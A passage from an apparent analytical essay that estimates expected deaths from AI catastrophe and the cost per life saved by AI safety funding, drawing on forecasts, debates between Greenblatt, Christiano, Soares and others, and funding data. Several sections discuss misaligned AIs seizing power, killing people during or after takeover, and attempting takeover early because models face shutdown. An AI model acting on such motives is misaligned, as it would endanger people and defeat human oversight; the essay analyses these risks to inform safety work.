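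But a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two does not prove that someone can forecast an unprecedented event decades away. On AI, the short-range record is also poor. In a 2025 check of the tournament's early results, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year. AI systems did so in July 2025. The AI Impacts surveys also suggest that researchers have underestimated the pace of progress. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Good forecasters should revise their dates in both directions as evidence arrives, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the earlier answers were biased. The Forecasting Research Institute's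 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel now also forecasts the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which should allow more direct checks.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress do not necessarily underestimate the danger. The panel's experts thought that a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the 2022 superforecasters assumed slow progress, applying the same factor would raise their estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the tournament experts' 3%. They presumably gave some weight to rapid progress already, so the correction should be smaller. Most of the gap between 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration must come from other disagreements, such as whether people could keep control of very capable systems.

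A calculation of expected lives can average the two groups' estimates, weighted by how likely each group is to be right. Someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right as the concerned group should use a probability of about 2.1% (0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%), which is 18 times the sceptics' figure. If the sceptics had said 0.01%, the average would still be 2.0%, because almost all of it comes from the high estimate and the weight given to it.

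## The death toll when some people survive

A single forecast of an AI catastrophe usually covers some events that kill everyone and others that leave survivors. The expected toll adds them up:

Expected deaths = the sum, over kinds of catastrophe, of (probability × number of deaths)

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people and a separate 4% chance of killing half of them. Extinction contributes 82 million expected deaths and the other catastrophe contributes 164 million, for a total of 246 million. Counting only extinction would include just a third of these deaths. If the full 5% risk were a risk of extinction, the total would be 410 million, so the fatality share, averaged across both kinds of catastrophe, is 246 ÷ 410, or 0.6.

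### A break-even calculation that counts only extinction

On an effective altruist forum, someone asked for an analysis showing that AI safety can compete with GiveWell's charities without counting future people. A reply imagined a donor with $500 million, who could either prevent 100,000 deaths at $5,000 each or roughly double everything that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety. With 8 billion people alive, the second option breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 100,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.00125 percentage points. One participant then guessed the actual reduction from four numbers:

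- an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, arrives in our lifetime
- a 5% chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe
- a 10% chance that an existential catastrophe kills everyone
- a 1% share of the problem solved by the money

Their product is 0.004 percentage points, or about 320,000 lives at roughly $1,600 each. This is about three times as many lives as the charities would save, a difference the participants considered too small to settle the matter.

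The third number implies that nine in ten existential catastrophes leave survivors, and the calculation assumes that nobody dies in those nine. If those nine kill half of humanity on average, the fatality share rises from 0.1 to 0.55 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The expected toll is then 5.5 times as high, and the same money saves 1.76 million lives at about $280 each. If they kill only a tenth of humanity, the same money saves about 610,000 lives. A participant pointed out that deaths in these other catastrophes might be significant, but nobody added them to the calculation. With the other three guesses unchanged, AI safety saves more lives than the charities whenever the fatality share is above about 3%.

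### Estimates of deaths after an AI takeover

The most detailed estimate is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of people alive today would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%.

He reaches these figures by considering three causes of death, the first of which is industry. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as possible would make the Earth uninhabitable, so everyone would die unless the AIs had some motive to spare people. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motive and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough, which makes about a 70% chance that people survive for this reason (0.85 × 0.8). Allowing for the possibility that some AIs care a lot about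 people or don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction.

The second cause is the struggle for power. If industry does not cause extinction, he expects the struggle to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. The third is an AI that actively wants people dead, which he thinks adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Combining all three causes gives the 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

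Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", but they are unusually convenient for counting present lives because he estimates the share of people now alive who would die. He allows 300 years for extinction to happen, which is long enough to include the deaths of people not yet born, but he has since explained that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years. His broad definition of death includes, for example, an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they want very different things.

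In a LessWrong comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar figure. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance at "more like a 50% than a 99%". In 2023 he put the probability of takeover at 22% and the probability that most people die because of one at 11%, which is half as high. He added that his probability of most people dying was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warns that if people permanently lose control of superintelligent AI, "most people could die". The statement doesn't estimate what share would die. With his earlier 50%, a 15% risk would mean about 615 million expected deaths, nearly all of them among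 people alive today because the period is so short.

Levin, replying to Greenblatt, put the expected toll of a takeover much higher, at about 89% of humanity, and expected outcomes to cluster at the extremes. Levin gave a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These probabilities add up to 100%, so they also cover futures without a takeover. The 89% seems to leave out the 63%. If the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, the expected toll over all futures is 33% of people, and 33% divided by the remaining 37% is 89%. Levin therefore seems to expect nearly every takeover to be very deadly.

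Levin argued that few AI catastrophes would kill about half of humanity, because people who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to keep deaths low until they collapse, as hospitals do when a pandemic overwhelms them. Levin compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. One weakness of the comparison is that passengers all go through the same crash, whereas a war or a pandemic can devastate some countries and largely miss others.

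Nate Soares argues in a post that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them all. In a 2025 book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky apply this conclusion to any superintelligence that a company builds with something like current techniques, writing that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). When commenters pressed him, Soares said he was not highly confident that nothing of humanity would survive, since an AI might, for example, sell scans of human brains to aliens. But he thought every plausible outcome involved something he would call death.

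The next table shows the expected number of lives saved under each view if work lowers the probability of takeover by one basis point while 8.2 billion people are alive.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction after takeover | Share of living people killed | Expected lives saved per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% | about 50% | 410,000 |
| Christiano | not given | about 50% | 410,000 |
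| Levin | up to 78%, including tiny remnants | about 89% | 730,000 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | near 100% | near 100% | 820,000 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of two, which is small compared with the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. Greenblatt thinks that whether the expected share is 25% or 90% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. That seems right for someone who mainly cares about who controls the long-term future, but for a donor comparing prices per life, each life is 3.6 times as expensive at 25% as at 90%, which could decide whether AI safety or a charity is the better buy.

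### What it would cost an AI to spare people

Soares and his critics disagree most about whether an AI would have a reason to leave people alive. Soares points out that plants and animals contain a lot of energy, which an AI could burn in addition to using the sun's. An AI that enclosed the sun to capture its light would freeze the Earth, even if it never attacked people directly. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI might find it easier to kill them than to monitor them forever.

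Christiano and Greenblatt reply that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Both guess that keeping the Earth habitable would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by no more than about a month. Greenblatt puts the loss at well below one billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. For comparison, Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or honouring gods they don't believe in. Another commenter under Soares's post estimated that even using several superintelligent guards to monitor each person would take much less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

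Saving everyone would take so few of the AI's resources that a very weak preference for doing so could be enough, if the AI had one. Greenblatt says it could come from training, or from deals with aliens or other distant civilisations that want humans to survive. But a billionth of the reachable universe is still at least a galaxy, and a reader objected that an AI with a slight preference for people might have a stronger preference for the galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt answered that he means an AI that will give up small amounts of resources to keep people alive, in the way that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics thought this was a human habit that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share.

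Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* took a similar view and gave slight caring at most a 10–15% chance, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. The reader argued that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care slightly, there would probably have been no takeover. Using 12% in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that slight caring saves people from about 70% to about 10%. The fatality share would then be around 90%, so most of the difference between Greenblatt's estimate and Levin's comes from this one judgement about an AI's motives.

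Even an AI that cared about people might not keep today's people alive. Soares suspects that an AI fond of "something kinda like humans" would build its own improved version of humans. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the biosphere. One of Soares's commenters suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to leave existing beings alone without wanting more, which would keep the death toll low. There is very little evidence for any of these views, because nobody has seen how an AI behaves once it no longer needs people.

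### Deaths in the struggle, and from industry

An AI may also kill people because it is weak or in a hurry. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs that shared the universe peacefully would gain almost nothing by finishing an industrial expansion a few days sooner, but in a war those days could decide which AI won, and one that slowed down to protect people might lose. The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people does not apply to such a race. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

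Many people could die before the AIs had full control. Greenblatt says that the takeover itself could kill a majority of humanity or almost nobody. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill, because it would struggle to secure power while billions of people could still resist, although it might also want to keep some of them as allies. Failed attempts add to the toll, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them benefits from releasing a pandemic. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AIs might attempt a takeover despite poor odds because companies usually shut down models after a fairly short time. A model might therefore try early and violently, or threaten violence, instead of waiting until it was strong enough to win without bloodshed.

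Work that prevents these early attempts could therefore save many people alive today even if AIs eventually took over peacefully, as Greenblatt briefly notes. An estimate based only on the probability of takeover would omit this benefit, which comes from lowering the fatality share.

The environmental danger comes from heat and pollution far beyond what present industry produces. Christiano considers this a more plausible and much more important cause of death than the loss of the sun. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion alone to kill about 30% of people, with half of this coming from extinction and half from outcomes in which some people survive the expansion. Levin doubted that such partial survival would be common, because people would resist before conditions became so bad.

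### Pandemics and wars without a takeover

AI could also cause mass death while people remained in control, if terrorists or governments used it to make weapons. In 2023 Christiano estimated an 11% chance that most people would die from AI takeover within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a further 9% chance that most would die in that period from other causes, such as war or terrorism. A calculation that covers only takeover therefore omits almost half of the risk he estimated.

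RAND researcher Michael Vermeer and two colleagues looked for ways AI could kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains why they ruled out nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all of its farmland, and even if they hit the most fuel-rich places, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. They thought a pandemic could cause extinction, but only with a combination of pathogens, followed by further action against communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tons of very powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI managed to hide their production.

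Whether a few people survive matters very little for a count of present lives. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could revive the species. Those survivors are decisive for RAND's question, but preventing the pandemic would still save 99.99% as many living people as preventing extinction. A nuclear war that killed nine tenths of humanity would kill 6.6 billion more people than one that killed a tenth, even though neither would cause extinction.

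Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI with permanent control would not need to act quickly, since it would have billions of years to kill the survivors. This strengthens the case that takeover leads to extinction, but it hardly raises the number of deaths among people alive today, because an AI that waited more than a century would mainly kill people who have not yet been born.

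Few sources estimate the death toll of AI-assisted pandemics. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that current models make the use of biological weapons more likely, and that flawed safety assessments create a false sense of security. They address the probability of an attack, which could kill anywhere from a handful of people to most of humanity.

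Samotsvety (2024) estimated a 2.2% chance that biological weapons would kill more than a million people in one year within the next decade, aggregating three forecasts of 2%, 2% and 2.5%. One of the forecasters noted that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a biological catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions a year at about 0.5%. The rarer event contributes much more to the expected death toll, since a 0.5% chance of even 100 million deaths is 500,000 expected deaths, while a 2.2% chance of one million is 22,000. Neither forecast is specifically about AI, so using them here would require an estimate of how much of the danger AI adds.

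### What the thresholds in forecasts leave open

Forecasting questions usually set a minimum death toll. The 2022 tournament and the current expert panel both use 10% of the world's population, which is about 820 million people today. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* expresses doubt that any event in recorded history would clearly qualify.

A catastrophe is defined by a minimum death toll, so the actual toll could be higher. In the scenario of rapid progress, the panel's median estimate is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. That implies 82 million expected deaths if a catastrophe would kill only the minimum number of people, and 820 million if it would kill everyone. In the slow scenario, the 2% chance implies 16 million to 160 million expected deaths.

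Forecasters in the tournament gave separate probabilities for extinction, which narrows the range. Subtracting the AI experts' 3% for extinction from their 12% for all such catastrophes leaves 9% for those with survivors, and the same subtraction leaves 1.75% for superforecasters. The next table shows the expected deaths under different assumptions about the catastrophes with survivors. It assumes that all 8.2 billion people are still alive when a catastrophe happens, and it combines medians that may come from different respondents.

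| 2022 forecasts for AI | Extinction only | Other catastrophes kill 10% | Other catastrophes kill 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 31 million | 46 million | 103 million |
| AI experts | 246 million | 320 million | 615 million |

If catastrophes short of extinction kill half of humanity, counting only extinction misses 60% of the expected deaths under the experts' forecasts and 70% under the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' figure is higher because they think a catastrophe is less likely to end in extinction.

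It isn't always clear which events an AI forecast should include. One Samotsvety forecaster wasn't sure whether to count a war caused by AI under AI or under war. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its panel about a catastrophe from any source. That question avoids the attribution problem, but the answers include dangers that work on AI can't reduce.

Other recent thresholds are less useful for counting deaths. In a study that MIT FutureTech published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. In the Forecasting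 Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, sceptics gave a 30% chance and concerned participants a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity by causing a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The two groups disagree far less on this question than on existential catastrophe, but it covers a thousand years, so almost none of the people it concerns are alive today.

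### Disasters that kill nobody, and shelters

Many people would call a permanent AI takeover an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, but preventing such a takeover adds nothing to expected lives saved. The measure also ignores suffering and the loss of freedom. If the AIs cured diseases that people would otherwise have died of, preventing the takeover could even lead to more deaths.

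People who work on AI often state their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but these figures are hard to use for estimating deaths because people define doom differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some mean extinction, while others include wider kinds of collapse. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. A separate poll with only 12 responses gave a median 15% chance of mass loss of life and a median 15% chance of disempowerment without it. A respondent who counted both as doom might report 30%, half of which would involve no mass death. With so few respondents, the polls mainly illustrate the problem.

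The opposite mistake is possible with measures that prevent extinction but save few lives. The same poll asked about a future in which an AI overheats the Earth, killing nearly everyone now alive, but keeps about a thousand people in a bunker, and their descendants later repopulate the planet.

A shelter has the same effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill everyone, and a shelter is certain to keep 10,000 people alive through it. The shelter lowers the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, which the formula with a fatality share of 1 converts into 82 million lives. The number of living people it saves in expectation is 1% of 10,000, or 100. The probability of the pandemic is still 1%, and the fatality share has hardly changed. For any measure that reduces the number of deaths in a catastrophe, the formula needs the fall in probability × fatality share:

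Expected lives saved = living people × (probability × fatality share without the measure − probability × fatality share with it)

Stores of seeds and technical manuals that help a few survivors rebuild also do little for people alive today, because they mostly benefit the survivors' descendants. Emergency food that kept billions of people from starving after a nuclear war would save many people alive today, even if the war posed no risk of extinction. A project like the .01% Fund, which looks for cheap ways to reduce existential risk, could therefore rank a shelter above the food, while a donor who counted only people alive today would choose the food.

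## How much risk a sum of money removes

The remaining factor in the formula is the fall in risk that a given sum will buy. Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not others, but NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out that randomised trials are impossible here because they would need several copies of the world. The published figures are therefore guesses, and some of the best known are only prices somebody was willing to pay.

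### Published prices

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours once estimated that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1%. When Eli Lifland reused this figure in 2022, he could not tell how many years the funding had to continue, or whether the 1% was absolute or relative. He assumed thirty years and a relative cut. With a starting risk of 10%, $3 billion then removes 0.1 percentage points, or $300 million per basis point. If the cut is absolute, the price is $30 million per basis point. The price could range from $1 million, if one year of funding is enough for an absolute cut, to $1 billion, if a relative cut takes a century.

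Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, thought the risk from AI was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had estimated, given the projects donors could fund. Some people who work on AI risk think it is much easier. Lifland discounted their estimates, partly because believing your work matters helps you keep doing it.

The range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point in *.01% Fund* is a target for projects that go well. It grew out of *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off ...* (2021), a forum post in which Linch asked how much donors should pay to remove 0.01% of existential risk and offered some "very fragile thoughts". Linch counted a catastrophe as existential if it permanently destroyed more than half of the value that life from Earth could achieve, so a takeover that killed no one might count. The fund would mainly have supported work outside AI safety,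 because Linch thought it was less clear what would help with AI safety. When a reader asked how much existing projects had reduced risk, Linch had no model for any of them and thought it unclear whether work on AI had so far raised or lowered risk.

Lifland nevertheless used the range as an estimate of what reducing risk costs. A reader objected that proposing to pay $500 per life saved does not show that anyone can save lives at that price. Linch defended the calculation as a first approximation, but said the numbers came mostly from an afternoon of thinking, whereas GiveWell's analyses take years. Linch also worried that too many people would rely on the numbers, and tentatively thought the true price was more likely to be above the range than below it.

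Other answers to the 2021 question were much higher, at $3.5 billion and $70 billion per basis point. These are break-even prices, calculated from what it costs to save lives in other ways. NunoSempere, who gave the $70 billion answer, now thinks people have often overvalued projects by confusing what a reduction in risk is worth with what it costs. As a comparison, he says a good pair of headphones is worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that because excellent ones cost less than $500.

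In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point, so a basis point costs $10 billion. They admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates. They may also have chosen the final figure before they worked out this reasoning. The blog post *Against longtermism* quotes what appears to be an earlier version of the paper, in which they just ask the reader to suppose that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001%.

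Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% as a highly conservative figure, and the expert estimates they cite are mostly between 1% and 10%. With a 5% risk and the same relative reduction, the price falls to $200 million per basis point. However, the catastrophes they describe include a permanent dictatorship supported by AI, which could leave most people alive, so the fatality share may be well below 1.

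NunoSempere instead estimated what the whole field of AI safety had achieved. He guessed that it had removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of existential risk, and that 300 to 10,000 people had each worked in it for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. Dividing the cost by the reduction gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. He preferred this method because he had some intuition about the effect of a whole field, but found the effect of one researcher too small to picture. The charity evaluator SoGive, which had commissioned the work a few years before he posted it, thought the field might be smaller and might have achieved more, either of which would lower the cost per basis point.

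Because the range is so wide, the choice of average matters. NunoSempere's median price is $27 million per basis point, but his mean is $94 billion, because the price becomes enormous in the few simulations where the field achieved almost nothing. Calculating expected lives saved requires the mean risk removed per dollar instead, which he estimates at 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or about $7 million per basis point. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the field made the risk worse. He notes that people from the same community were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the success of these companies attracted less scrupulous imitators. If the field has increased the risk overall, the average risk removed per dollar is negative, although a particular research grant could still help.

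He also proposed that donors reject projects that cost more than about $3 billion per basis point, arguing that they are probably grossly inefficient. He based this maximum on an imaginary programme that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and turns certain doom into certain safety. Even the maximum isn't very high for someone who counts only present lives. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, $3 billion per basis point is about $3,700 per life.

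### A figure borrowed from biology

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that spending $250 billion would reduce the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century by at least 1% in relative terms. Writers often use this estimate for biological risk. According to Greaves and MacAskill, the $250 billion comes from World Bank figures for strengthening healthcare systems. It is at the extreme upper end of what such a programme might cost, and the programme is not specifically designed to prevent extinction.

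The price of removing a basis point of risk depends on the starting risk, for which Millett and Snyder-Beattie give estimates from 1 in 50 to 1 in 600,000. The highest comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference. The lowest combines estimates of how often research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic with an assumption that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a ratio they call "somewhat arbitrary". Greaves and MacAskill averaged the results of the two lower methods and got 1 in 22,000, which implies $55 trillion per basis point. Lifland used the same $250 billion with Ord's 3% risk, which implies $83 billion per basis point.

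Lifland then reduced his cost per life about a hundredfold, because the original estimate was so conservative and because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. His final figure works out to $2.4 billion for a 1% cut. In the same post he assumed that nuclear risk was as easy to reduce as biological risk, but he used $25 billion for a 1% cut in nuclear risk. He had no separate evidence for either of these lower prices.

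The estimate is even less useful for counting lives saved among people alive today, because it includes only the reduction in extinction risk, not the smaller pandemics that the same money would prevent. If one laboratory pandemic in 10,000 kills all 8.2 billion people, extinction adds an average of 820,000 deaths per pandemic. In the risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, an ordinary influenza pandemic from a laboratory kills between 4 million and 80 million people. Most of the living people saved by better healthcare would therefore be saved from pandemics that humanity survives. Better hospitals also would not stop an AI takeover, so the estimate doesn't show how hard a takeover is to prevent.

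The next table converts the main figures to the same unit.

| Figure | Starting risk | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, absolute cut over 30 years | not needed | $30 million |
| 80,000 Hours, relative cut over 30 years | 10% | $300 million |
| *.01% Fund*, target price | not needed | $100 million to $1 billion |
| NunoSempere, technical AI safety | not needed | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
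| Greaves and MacAskill, AI | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's relative cut, higher risk | 5% | $200 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's relative cut, Ord's biological risk | 3% | $83 billion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's relative cut, lower biological risk | 1 in 22,000 | $55 trillion |

### A model of diminishing returns

The price per basis point can't stay fixed as spending grows. At $30 million per basis point, $30 billion would eliminate a 10% risk. Greaves and MacAskill expect fairly strongly diminishing returns, partly because researchers have observed them in many other fields.

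A simple way to include this is to assume that each doubling of the total effort so far, S, removes the same share r of the remaining risk p. If r is 5%, going from $1 billion to $2 billion lowers a 10% risk to 9.5%. The next doubling costs $2 billion and lowers it to about 9.0%. When total spending has grown from S to T, the number of doublings is log₂(T/S), so:

Risk at total spending T = p × (1 − r)^log₂(T/S)

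This is the same as p × (T/S)^(−k), where k = ln(1/(1 − r)) ÷ ln 2. The slope of the curve at T = S gives the effect of the next unit of spending:

Risk removed by the next unit ≈ p × ln(1/(1 − r)) ÷ (S × ln 2)

For r = 5%, k is 0.0513 ÷ 0.693, or 0.074. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 5% and that $1 billion has already been spent on reducing it. The next $1 million is a thousandth of that total, so it lowers the risk by 0.05 × 0.074 × 0.001, or 3.7 in a million. Multiplying by 8.2 billion people gives about 30,000 expected lives saved, at about $33 per life.

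A sceptic might start from the superforecasters' 0.38% risk and assume that $10 billion has already been spent. The next $1 million then saves about 230 people, at $4,300 each. The cost per life is 130 times as high, because the risk is 13 times lower and the existing total is ten times larger. In general:

Cost per life saved ≈ S ÷ (k × p × living people)

The total already spent therefore matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. Doubling the total doubles the cost per life saved, while doubling the probability halves it.

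### How much grant-makers have spent

The world spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, according to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile by 80,000 Hours. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the main funders of AI safety. Their grants for 2025 total about $570 million, and they expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

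These totals are approximate. They count some money twice because some funders give to others on the list, although Manifund doesn't expect this to change the overall picture. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a version of the list on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how the compiler estimated some of the figures. For one funder, the compiler had only two amounts to go on, $130 million in grants so far and a planned $1 billion in giving across all causes.

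S is a running total, so it should also include earlier years. Longterm Wiki (2026), a database with automated fact-checks, repeats a LessWrong author's count of $336 million in AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy from 2017 to 2024. Adding spending from the two recent years brings the total to about $2.75 billion, and other funders' earlier grants probably raise it to around $3 billion by the end of 2026. With r still at 5%, saving a life costs about $100 if the risk is 5%, or $1,300 if it is 0.38%.

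But S should arguably also include future spending. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2022 that tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars would probably go into reducing existential risk over the following decades. If other donors would eventually have paid for the same project, a donation today in effect pays for whatever the last dollars of that total buy. Todd thought those dollars would probably be 10 to 100 times less effective than the first billion.

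At the rate expected for 2026, grant-makers' total would pass $10 billion around the end of 2030. Using $10 billion as S instead of $3 billion raises the cost per life to about $330 at a 5% risk. The later total also fits a forecast of catastrophe better, because a forecaster who says 5% presumably expects safety work to continue. But it is too pessimistic if a project has to happen now to be useful, for example because it trains people who will be needed in 2028, or if the catastrophe would come before the rest of the money arrives.

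### Testing the assumption

Todd's range roughly matches the doubling model. Raising total spending from $50 million to $1 billion takes 4.3 doublings. The average dollar of that increase achieves about ten times as much as a dollar spent when the total is $3 billion, and about a hundred times as much as one spent when it is $32 billion. On this model, the value of an extra dollar spent on AI safety has already gone through the first tenfold fall that Todd described.

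Lifland replied that AI safety had not yet settled on its basic methods, so there might never have been easy gains for the first donors. He was also unsure whether earlier work, apart from recruiting people, had done more good than harm. Todd answered that his best guess was still logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of resources does about as much as the last, perhaps with slightly increasing returns for the first $100 million or the first hundred people. David Denkenberger's cost-effectiveness analyses also assumed logarithmic returns, but only for roughly the first $3 billion spent on AI safety, a total that grant-makers are now reaching. Jones needs a similar assumption to work out how much a country should spend.

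New AI systems may create new easy gains. Nobody could study the failures of today's models before those models existed, and some research on older systems has probably lost its value. If so, old spending should count for less in S. This would barely change the result now, since nearly 90% of the $2.75 billion falls in 2025 and 2026.

The speed of growth is a bigger problem, because in the model, $2 billion has the same effect whether it is spent in one year or over ten. Grant-makers expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, but they can't train experienced researchers or reviewers that quickly. In a 2026 argument about how fast OpenAI's foundation should give its money away, one participant feared that billions for AI safety would attract fraud and a great deal of confused, mediocre research. The other thought a foundation could hire experienced grant-makers, but agreed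 that giving is harder in AI safety than in global health.

Even if the shape of the curve is right, the 5% is only an example, but published figures can be used to check it. An extra $100 million a year would have tripled the $50 million that 80,000 Hours counted for 2020, and a tripling is about 1.6 doublings. If that cut the risk by 1% in relative terms, r would be 0.6%. If it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, r would be 6.4%. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate can be converted the same way. If grant-makers had spent $300 million by 2021, another $1 billion would be about two doublings, and a relative cut of 1% would imply an r of about 0.5%. They meant the 1% as a minimum, so their best guess for r would be higher.

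Past spending provides another check on r. Total spending has doubled about ten times since it was $3 million. If each doubling removed 5% of the risk, and the risk is now 5%, it would have been 8.4% without that spending, so AI safety work would already have removed more than three percentage points. NunoSempere thought two points was a reasonable upper limit. That limit implies an r of at most 3.3%, or nearly 5% if doublings are counted from $30 million. An r of 5% is therefore optimistic, though someone who thinks the field has achieved a lot could defend it.

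Lowering r from 5% to 0.5% makes the cost per life saved about ten times as high. At a 5% risk and total spending of $3 billion, that cost rises from about $100 to about $1,000.

### Spending by companies and governments

The $3 billion leaves out safety work that AI companies and governments pay for. This spending is hard to count because research that makes a chatbot follow instructions may both sell more subscriptions and make a dangerous system easier to control. The next table shows how much including it could matter. The last row uses a total of $30 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, to include spending by companies and governments. The costs are calculated for a catastrophe that would kill 8.2 billion people.

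| Total spending S | Risk 5%, r = 5% | Risk 5%, r = 0.5% | Risk 0.38%, r = 5% | Risk 0.38%, r = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $100 | $1,000 | $1,300 | $13,000 |
| $10 billion | $330 | $3,400 | $4,300 | $44,000 |
| $30 billion | $990 | $10,000 | $13,000 | $133,000 |

Company spending belongs in S if it buys the same things as donations. Once a company's researchers have found and published a way to detect deception in a model, a charity gains nothing by paying someone to find it again. But companies have little commercial reason to pay for some kinds of work, such as campaigning for laws that would restrict them. For a grant for such work, the relevant total is what others have spent on similar work, which may be much less than $3 billion. The companies' research still affects the calculation by lowering the probability of catastrophe, but a forecaster's estimate should already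 allow for that.

Anyone who adds company spending to S also has to reconsider r. The r of 0.6% derived from the 80,000 Hours figure is for a doubling of the $50 million that the organisation counted. If companies were spending another $450 million at the time, the extra $100 million would have increased the total by only a fifth, or about a quarter of a doubling, and the same 1% cut would imply an r of 3.7%. The larger S and the larger r partly cancel out, so adding the companies' money to S without changing r would make donations look less effective than the original estimate implied.

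## How much risk one more researcher removes

The calculation is the same for someone giving a career instead of money, except that its unit is a person or a *researcher-year*, which is one year of full-time work by one researcher. One 2026 estimate of the lives saved per researcher-year ranges from one to about 25,000. Most of that range comes from guesses about how much risk the whole field will remove and how many people will share the work.

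### Microdooms per career

The 2023 post that defined the microdoom gives three models of what one more career in AI safety achieves. It assumes that 350 people work in the field and that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

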